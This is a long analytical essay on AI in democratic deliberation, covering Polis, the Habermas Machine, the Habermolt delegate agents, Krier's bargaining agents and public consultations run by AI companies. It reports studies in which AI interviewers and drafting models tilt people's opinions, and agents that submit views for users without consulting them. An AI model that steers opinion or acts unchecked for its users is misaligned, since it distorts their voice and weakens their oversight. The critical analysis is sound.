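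### Maps, slates and AI delegates

On Polis, an online platform for large discussions, participants write short statements and vote on one another's. The software records the votes in a matrix with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then reduces the matrix to a two-dimensional map and groups people who voted alike, rather than trying to produce a single statement.

The filled cells hold votes that people cast, whereas the Habermas Machine's simulated elections use predicted rankings. But many cells stay empty, because new statements keep arriving and few people vote on all of them. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that the usual way of grouping people can put some of them in a group whose centre is far from their views.

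Polis highlights statements with what its developers call group-informed consensus. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes these as statements likely to win approval both inside and outside any given group. Suppose the software finds one group of 80 people and another of 20. One statement has the support of 90% of the large group and 10% of the small one, which is 74% of people overall. Another has 70% support in both groups. The first wins on a simple count, but the second ranks higher on group-informed consensus. How the software divides people into groups can therefore determine which statements count as common ground.

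*It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, cites a randomised trial by Venkat in which participants felt better represented by a summary chosen with a method from voting theory than by Polis's own summary.

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write a short list of statements, with a guarantee about whom the list represents. If 100 people get five statements, any 20 of them are enough to deserve one. If some possible statement would represent all 20 well, the list must match at least one of them with a statement that represents that person at least that well. The guarantee covers every statement that could be written, not only those somebody has proposed, but the other 19 people may be represented less well.

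It also assumes the model can predict perfectly how well any statement represents any person, and can write the best statement for any set of people. The researchers tested how close a real model comes to this, using opinions on abortion policy. They condensed the views of 100 Americans into five statements, showed these to 100 others, and matched each statement with 20 of them. Of this second group, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

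Matching equal numbers of people to each statement stops the list from misleading readers about how common each view is. A sequel, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), explains that a list with one statement for a policy and one against gives both opinions equal space even if far more people hold one.

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents deliberate for people. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent interviews its user, keeps a written memory of their views and then joins discussions without consulting them. The agent writes an opinion, ranks the proposed group statements and may add one of its own. The site uses the Schulze method, a ranked voting system, to choose the winning statement. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

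Users of the site spend little time on it, but their agents write similar opinions. On a scale where identical texts score 1, opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same discussion. The average was 0.649 when agents first interviewed their users about the topic, though only 33 opinions were written this way. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the words "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. This fits Flechtner's finding that groups of AI agents start with about a third of the diversity of human assemblies.

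Users can correct anything their agent writes, but of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, only eight had revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. When someone makes a correction, the site can't distinguish an agent's mistake from a change of mind. The correction may update the agent's memory, but it doesn't change opinions the agent has already submitted elsewhere.

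### How individual errors reach the collective result

Suppose an AI system predicts the nine residents' rankings correctly, except that it puts C first and B second for the two residents who like B best. C now has five of the nine first choices and wins under plurality, instant runoff and the Schulze method. It also wins the Borda count, with 10 points to B's 9 and A's 8.

The same thing happens if the prediction is right because an AI interviewer led those two residents to prefer C. The council could discover a wrong prediction by asking the residents, but residents who had been led to prefer C would confirm the ranking.

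Interviewing more people fixes only some errors. Suppose 49% of 10,000 residents support a congestion charge. If the system misreads 5% of supporters as opponents and 5% of opponents as supporters, it will report about 49.1% support, still short of a majority. But if the wording of a follow-up question moves a net 3% of residents towards the charge, support reaches 52%, which is a majority. Interviewing a million residents would make the 52% more precise but would not remove the effect of the wording.

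When one model serves everyone, its errors are more likely to push everyone the same way. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that language models from several families systematically tilt texts in particular directions when they draft or improve people's writing on contested topics. In simulations using real data, social networks could amplify this tilt until it shifted collective opinion. The paper also examines a feature on the social network X that uses the AI model Grok to explain posts. On abortion, the explanations favoured the pro-life side because of one part of the instructions X had given the model.

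Other errors mainly affect particular people. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that the Habermas Machine may predict rankings less accurately for people who write most naturally in non-standard English or another language. Their votes in the simulated election would then count as much as anyone else's but reflect their preferences less accurately. The real vote in step five catches some of these mistakes, but members see only four of the 64 initial drafts, so they can't choose one that the simulated elections wrongly discarded. The 2026 paper sensibly proposes showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct them, although Habermolt's experience suggests that few would.

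### Changing opinions openly

Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, is meant to change people's answers. Organisers survey a representative sample, provide balanced briefing materials, hold moderated discussions and then repeat the survey. They want to educate participants and to learn what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) cites Fishkin's finding that about 70% of participants change their views.

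Under the discovery assumption, a procedure that changed most people's answers would be a very bad measuring instrument. A deliberative poll escapes this objection because it doesn't present the answers people give after deliberating as what they thought all along. Participants know they are there to learn and discuss, and anyone can compare their answers from before and after. Whoever writes the briefing can still bias the process, but critics can read one briefing much more easily than thousands of private conversations with an AI. The result also describes only the people who deliberated. The rest of the public has not changed its mind and may not accept a decision that assumes it has.

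AI can take part in this kind of exercise if researchers measure opinions often enough. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 1,173 Americans discuss a policy in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with an AI that asked about their reasoning and how an opponent might think. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The groups that had talked to the AI scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on an index of discussion quality, which covered justification, respect and effort to find agreement. The same language model questioned participants and scored the discussions, though checks against people's ratings and another model supported its scores.

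The researchers asked for people's opinions at the start, after the reflection or video, and after the group discussion. Those who talked to the AI changed their opinions during that conversation, while the others changed theirs during the group discussion. If the researchers had asked only at the start and end, they would have attributed the earlier changes to the discussion. The Habermas Machine could likewise record each member's position after every step and print the first and last counts beneath the group statement. Readers would then know whether a statement that four of five members support started with four supporters or two.

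## Whether better elicitation can settle a political question

Some political disputes continue because nobody can easily find out what everyone affected would accept. If AI systems made this easy, people might settle many of these disputes among themselves, and governments would have better guidance on the rest.

### Agents that bargain for people

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier makes the boldest case that better elicitation can settle a political question. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He imagines everyone having a personal AI agent that learns their preferences and bargains for them with other people's agents.

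The idea builds on the work of economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could strike a private deal without regulation if bargaining were cheap and easy. Bargaining is usually expensive and difficult because the people affected have to find one another, agree on terms and make sure that everyone keeps to them. When these transaction costs are higher than the deal is worth, governments tend to impose a blunt rule instead. Krier suggests that agents could do this work for pennies, instead of the $10,000 it now costs in legal fees.

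Suppose a family has a child with asthma, and their agent sets a price for letting a diesel truck use their street. The truck's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour, then either pays or reroutes the truck. If a neighbour in labour needs a clear road to the hospital, everyone's agents drop their prices at once. Agents could also organise people who now have little say. Ten thousand residents who learn that a factory plans to increase its emissions could instantly form a coalition and name a joint price.

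A single homeowner could block a building project by demanding a fortune. To prevent this, Krier proposes a bargaining club. Each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, software turns these figures into one offer to the developer, and every member receives the same payment if the deal goes through. Krier says members do best by being honest, because overstating their figure can block the deal but can't raise the payment.

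If the price has to satisfy every member of the club, a member can gain by exaggerating. Suppose five homeowners would accept $10,000, $20,000, $20,000, $30,000 and $50,000. The common price then has to be $50,000. If the last homeowner claims to need $60,000, and the developer is willing to pay $300,000 in total, all five receive $60,000 each. The members' own figures set the price in the club, whereas a roulette wheel set the offer when Lichtenstein and Slovic bought bets from their participants, so nobody in their study could gain by exaggerating.

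Krier also suggests a regular tax on the price a person claims, which would make bluffing expensive. But the tax would fall just as heavily on a pensioner who really would refuse almost any sum to lose her view.

### Discussion on a larger scale

Tessler and colleagues (2026) make a more cautious case, based on James Fishkin's trilemma. Three democratic goals are hard to achieve together: everyone takes part, each person counts equally, and people think the issue through. A national vote includes everyone equally but doesn't require discussion. An online forum allows discussion, but organised groups can dominate it. A deliberative poll gives a balanced group time to think, but the group is small.

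AI mediation might ease this conflict. A system like the Habermas Machine can read far more opinions than a human mediator and give each person's predicted ranking equal weight. Another AI could answer people's factual questions beforehand and help them put their views into words.

Tessler and colleagues illustrate what is at stake with the American system for allocating kidneys. In the early 2000s it was based on patients' time on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant would add. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and ignored medical urgency. After 20 years and many rounds of public consultation, officials adopted a formula with ten variables, which doctors and patient groups widely praised. If AI could have shortened the process by even a few years, some patients would have benefited from the fairer rule sooner.

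The paper proposes including 1,000 residents in one discussion by dividing them into 100 tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each cluster, and then among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level, which is easier than checking one summary of 1,000 opinions.

However, the seating could affect the outcome. If every stage simply adopted the view of six out of ten, a view could win with the support of six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 of the 1,000 residents. The machine looks for wording that others can also accept, which should soften the effect, but whoever assigns people to tables would still have some power over the result.

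Tessler and colleagues treat the system's statements as proposals for people to criticise, approve or reject, and don't want the system to make binding policy. They leave open whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real.

### What information can settle

Critics of such proposals object that they offer a technical fix for a political problem. The objection has three premises:

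1. Political disputes concern conflicting interests, power and who may decide.
2. Elicitation supplies information about what people want.
3. Information alone doesn't authorise anyone to make a decision.

If all three are true, better elicitation can't settle a political dispute, however accurate it becomes.

Some disputes come from missing information, so the claim about conflicting interests is too broad. Suppose a council plans to close a street to cars. Shopkeepers object because they need deliveries, and parents support the plan because their children walk to school there. An AI system interviews both groups and finds that the deliveries all come before 7 a.m. and the children all come after 8. A closure that starts at 7:30 gives both groups what they want. Tessler and colleagues think that governments, university boards and neighbourhood associations often fail to reflect people's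 interests simply because they don't know the range of views. That seems plausible, especially for local matters that no election is fought over.

Better elicitation could resolve only part of the kidney case. Officials could learn from consultation about harms they had overlooked. But when two patients need the same kidney, only one can have it, however well officials understand what each wants. Someone also has to decide how much each of the ten variables counts, and any choice will favour some patients over others.

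A survey only supplies information, but Krier's agents also make contracts. If everyone affected freely accepts a deal, their consent is a good reason to consider the matter settled. But the deal they reach depends on the rights they start with.

Suppose a detour would cost the delivery company $15. The family with the asthmatic child would want at least $40 to put up with the truck, but can afford only $5 to keep it away. If the family has a right to clean air, the company would have to pay at least $40, so it takes the detour. If the company has a right to use the road, the family would have to pay at least $15, so the truck drives past the house. The agents have represented everyone's preferences perfectly in both cases, but the outcome depends on who has the right.

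Krier accepts this. He calls the starting rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality" and notes that a poor farmer may sell the right to pollute at a low price just because he needs the cash. He would begin with the rights courts already recognise and leave any changes to democratic politics. This is sensible, but it means residents who disagree about whether clean air is a right can't settle the question by bargaining.

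He also wants people to settle some matters with money and others, such as the character of a neighbourhood, with equal votes regardless of wealth. Yet when he discusses an ugly building in a residential area, he has the developer buy the residents' agreement and calls it "a simple matter of economics". A wealthy developer and a street of tenants would probably disagree about which method to use, and that choice could decide the outcome.

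Krier takes a further problem from the economist Daron Acemoglu. A government can't credibly promise to keep a bargain, because no higher authority can make it do so. Krier hopes that public prices and automated auditing would discourage abuse, and they might, but only if the government lets the auditing continue.

Making it easier to express a preference can even remove information. A reader who commented on Krier's essay pointed out that some of the effort is useful because it shows how much people care. AI has made it easy to send out hundreds of tailored job applications, so employers now learn less from each one. Similarly, if 300 people each spend an evening writing to a council about a library closure, the council learns that they care about it. If agents can send 30,000 objections with no effort from their users, the council will find it harder to tell who minds.

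The most convincing claim is that information doesn't authorise a decision. A surgeon who is certain that a patient would agree to an operation normally still has to ask, because knowing what he would say isn't the same as having his consent. Similarly, an accurate prediction that 60% of residents would vote for a tram line isn't a vote. Voters can change their minds before polling day, and by voting they take some responsibility for the result.

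Even so, a council that has found out who would lose from its plan has a better claim to decide than one that never asked. If a careful inquiry found that every resident wanted the tram, few people would care who ordered it.

### A collective will that depends on the procedure

The objection so far has been that there is a fact about what the public wants, but knowing it is not enough to settle a political question. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue that no such fact exists apart from the procedure that produces it. They extend psychologists' doubts about the discovery assumption from individuals to a whole society.

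They give three reasons. Reasonable ways of combining the same rankings can produce different winners, as happened with the nine residents and their plot of land. People's preferences also depend on the setting in which they express them. Someone may vote one way in secret and another in public, and neither vote is obviously their real preference, since secrecy protects voters from pressure and publicity makes them answerable to others. Finally, political thinkers have never agreed on what the will of the people is. Rousseau used "general will" to mean both the result of a majority vote held under the right conditions and what each citizen would decide after proper reflection, and these can differ.

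Revel and Pénigaud think some summaries of public opinion are more reasonable than others. A reasonable one changes when people's opinions change, gives them an interpretation of themselves that they can accept or reject, and may turn out to be wrong. They compare it to a compass that helps travellers find their way, rather than a surveyor's fixed marker. An AI summary might show that a town's landlords and tenants both want faster repairs, which would be worth knowing but wouldn't oblige the town to adopt any particular policy.

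They also consider an obvious reply. Elections are crude and depend on procedure too, so why not replace them with something more sensitive? In *Franchise*, a 1955 story by Isaac Asimov, a computer called Multivac briefly interviews a single citizen and then decides who should run the country. Revel and Pénigaud reject a real Multivac on three grounds:

- **Transparency.** Everyone can see how a vote counts, and can see that everyone else sees it. Nobody can follow how a language model weighs thousands of written opinions, so people can't give informed consent to the result.
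- **Accountability.** Citizens can hold an official to the principles she has stated. A language model can produce a plausible justification for almost anything, and it bears no responsibility for the outcome.
- **Deference.** If people believed that the system was wiser than they were, nobody would feel qualified to challenge it. They would lose the standing of equals who govern themselves.

These grounds support their conclusion better than the absence of a collective will does. If a decision could bind people only by expressing a collective will that already existed, election results couldn't bind anyone either. But the absence of such a will does rule out the claim that an AI summary deserves special authority because it has measured what the people want.

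The transparency argument is strong but has limits. Few voters could explain the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, but anyone with the ballots can repeat the count. A language model, by contrast, may summarise the same 1,000 opinions differently on a second run. A town could avoid much of this problem by having the AI draft several options and then holding an ordinary vote on them, though the AI would still influence which options reached the ballot.

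Revel and Pénigaud worry most about governments that claim to have measured the people's will perfectly. Such a government could dismiss its opponents as enemies of what the people, including those opponents, supposedly want. When there is a visible gap between the public and its representatives, people can argue that the representatives have got it wrong. If citizens let AI summaries bind them, they would gradually give up that ability and their control over decisions, which Revel and Pénigaud call disempowerment.

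They also warn that leaders could use the summaries to justify choices they had already made. For example, a mayor who has decided to sell a park could commission an AI consultation, find a sentence in the summary about "more flexible use of public land", and cite it as the residents' wish. Keeping the summary advisory doesn't prevent this and may make it easier, because she can quietly ignore any summary that doesn't suit her.

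Revel and Pénigaud would like researchers to develop an "AI Reflector", which would prompt people to think about their views and then summarise where they agree and where they can't. They list this design as free of framing because people answer in their own words, but that is too hopeful. In the immigration experiment, answers differed after an AI interview even though the interviewer had instructions not to lead people. Revel and Pénigaud recognise that people may rely too heavily on the AI or give in to its suggestions, and they want experienced human facilitators to help test for this.

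### Adding up preferences or changing them

A political procedure can take people's preferences as they are or try to improve them. In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster (1986) contrasts these aims. On the market view, people bring fixed and opposing private interests to politics, express them in a secret vote, and want the best available compromise. On the forum view, they must discuss their wishes in public, and the discussion should turn those wishes towards the common good.

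Elster finds the market view inadequate for three reasons. People may misstate their preferences to get a better result. They may not have formed those preferences freely, like the fox who decided the grapes were sour. And politics has to aim at justice as well as efficiency.

Suppose a charity wants to open a hostel for recovering addicts. A resident who would rather have it in someone else's street can tell his agent to ask for $5,000. At a public meeting, he would have to give a reason that people in the other street could accept, and he might discover that he doesn't have one. Krier's bargaining would register how strongly he feels without requiring him to justify it. But a confident speaker can dominate a meeting, and a shy resident with a good reason may never speak.

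The Habermas Machine falls between the two views. Many participants change their position, but not by arguing with one another. Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the design treats people's preferences as if they had formed before deliberation, then looks for the statement that best satisfies them. He grants that the machine may prompt people to reflect on their own, but they never have to justify their views to anyone who disagrees.

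Palomo Hernández also thinks the designers of the Habermas Machine misread the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Habermas wanted people to enter a discussion willing to reach agreement, but he called consensus "unattainable" and accepted that a good discussion may end without it. Palomo Hernández argues that the machine, by contrast, fails unless it produces an agreed statement.

This criticism is only partly fair. Tessler and colleagues point out that a group statement can take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which would be useful to a council even if it settled nothing. But a developer has to ask for such statements, and a system that selects drafts by predicted popularity may choose vaguer ones. Palomo Hernández's complaint that the machine maximises the group's total satisfaction is truer of a 2022 predecessor than of the machine itself, which counts rankings.

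In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can help people deliberate. He asks whether a machine-generated consensus is the right kind of agreement, whether it is morally inclusive, and what it would mean for people's practical autonomy. A family argument illustrates part of this concern. If two sisters both sign a paragraph written by a mediator, they may have reached an understanding, or they may have found words that let them stop talking about the dispute.

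Alvaro Oleart and Palomo Hernández look beyond the discussion to the distribution of power. In Zaghouani's summary of their 2025 critique, they argue that "technosolutionism", the belief that technology can solve social problems, takes the politics out of disputes and bypasses the organisations that connect citizens to government. Tenants who each send a private opinion to an AI system don't meet one another, form a union or plan a rent strike, so the council may receive an excellent summary of their complaints without their landlord losing any power.

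Krier might reply that agents could create such a union in seconds. That would help where tenants mainly struggle to find one another. But much of a union's strength comes from its members' willingness to act together even when they could lose by it, and agents can't create that willingness by agreeing on a joint demand. The factory can ignore the 10,000 residents' price unless they have a legal right to refuse or some other way to put pressure on it.

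### Public input to AI companies

The people who run a consultation can influence its outcome without changing any answers, because they choose the questions and the participants and decide how to use the results. In the Habermas Machine experiments, a language model generated questions from examples that the designers had written. One example was whether horoscopes are good for people to read, and Palomo Hernández notes that the designers could instead have included questions about regulating large technology companies. Another was about increasing corporate taxes "further", which may suggest that they have already gone up a lot. The designers then removed questions that they thought would attract extremist or offensive answers. Palomo Hernández concedes that a group could use the machine on questions of its own choosing.

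AI companies have begun consulting the public about their own products and policies. Anthropic (2026) published the first results of its Public Record, a survey of people's hopes and fears about AI. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to compare public views with the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

| | Anthropic's Public Record | OpenAI's collective alignment |
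|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 51,993 people in the United States, aged 16 and over | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English |
| What they did | Chose from lists of hopes, harms and policies | Ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained why |
| Who chose the material | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who decides what changes | Anthropic, for its own conduct | OpenAI's internal reviewers |

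Anthropic's survey has a much better sample than its 81,000 interviews, which covered only people who already used Claude. The survey company YouGov recruited participants from its online panel, and Anthropic weighted the answers to match the American population. Of the respondents, 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. When asked to choose the three best ways to make AI serve humanity, 47% included holding companies legally liable for harm, 44% included putting safety before growth, and 27% included slowing development for safety's sake.

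Anthropic committed to repeating the survey regularly and said it planned to extend it to other countries. It wrote that it and other companies could better meet the public's hopes and concerns if they measured them more clearly. But it didn't name any decision for which the results would be binding, or say what level of support for slowing down would lead it to slow down. It said its own proposals for compulsory independent testing and a government power to block dangerous systems were relevant to the findings, but it didn't say the findings had led to them.

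OpenAI's exercise came closer to a decision. The company had an AI model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may slightly overstate agreement with the Model Spec, because OpenAI had trained the model on data about human preferences, which could have influenced how it interpreted the rules.

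Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers accepted some, postponed some and rejected some as wrong in principle or impractical. OpenAI committed to putting the accepted changes into the next version of the Model Spec, and it released the participants' answers for other researchers to use. It did not promise to follow the majority, and said it was less likely to accept changes to its highest-level rules.

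There are good reasons not to make such results binding. Participants judged each prompt on its own, so they might favour a permissive rule without thinking about how someone could use it to manipulate many people. A vote by 1,000 people OpenAI selected would also be a weak basis for binding its other users. But OpenAI didn't ask participants afterwards whether the proposed changes reflected what they had meant. It acknowledged this, and also that an update process with so many automated parts might not be legitimate enough.

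In a later account of the Model Spec, OpenAI described collective alignment as one of the ways "to help keep humanity in control" of AI. That overstates what this exercise gave people. OpenAI listened to the participants, and some of them got a change they wanted, but the company chose the prompts, recruited the participants and could refuse any request. It could have given them more control without promising to do whatever they asked, for instance by letting an outside body choose half the prompts and agreeing to answer that body's objections in public.

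A survey can't settle who should be in control either. More Americans trusted independent experts (43%) or the federal government (20%) to make decisions about AI than trusted AI companies (15%). These figures are good evidence that people don't want companies to decide alone, but they don't establish which experts should decide, who would appoint them, or what should happen if a company disagreed.

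### Existing inequalities of voice

People who object that AI systems shape political preferences have to account for how much other institutions already do so. Parties decide which issues to fight over, and newspapers decide which to put on the front page. Revel and Pénigaud cite sociologists who argue that pollsters help create public opinion by deciding what is worth asking about. Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people study an issue and make recommendations, depend on organisers who set the question and pick the experts. Typically only 8% to 13% of the people invited agree to take part.

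So influence alone doesn't disqualify AI systems. One difference is that rival parties and newspapers contradict each other in public, while a single company's model could question millions of people in private and favor the same side every time. This is more a reason to use several independent models and publish their instructions than to avoid AI systems altogether.

Refusing to use AI would also leave current inequalities in place. Tessler and colleagues observe that existing consultations tend to over-represent groups with more time, better coordination or more knowledge of the process. A night-shift worker who struggles with written English is unlikely to submit four pages on a planning application, but she could explain her objection to an AI system in her own language. The system's summary might be imperfect, but without it she may not be heard at all.

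It is less certain whether bargaining agents would reduce inequality. Krier proposes public funding to give poorer people a basic agent, much as the state provides a lawyer for defendants who can't afford one. He is optimistic partly because a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But a negotiation may well favor the person with the better agent, an advantage that a better phone doesn't give in a call. The comparison with public defenders is also worrying, because rich defendants still hire their own lawyers.

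Advisory systems avoid much of the objection if people can challenge what the systems say about them. Zaghouani proposes a design that lets participants trace each clause of a group statement to the contributions behind it. The system would test these links by removing a contribution and checking whether the clause changes. Each statement would list the conflicts it leaves unresolved. Participants could challenge clauses that misrepresent them, and those whose views are in a small minority would get extra challenges. No statement would stand until people had ratified it.

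Nobody has yet tested this proposed system, and people may not use the rights it gives them, just as few Habermolt users revised what their agents wrote. A council could make errors easier to catch by paying a random sample of participants to go through the summary line by line.

Suppose the council with the empty plot of land uses AI to collect objections from people who never come to meetings, draft several plans, and list who would lose under each. The councillors then debate the plans in public, vote, and face the residents at the next election. The argument against technical fixes has little force here, because the AI supplied information and drafts, while councillors whom the residents can vote out made the decision. It would have much more force if the council declared a vote unnecessary because the AI had already found out what the residents wanted.
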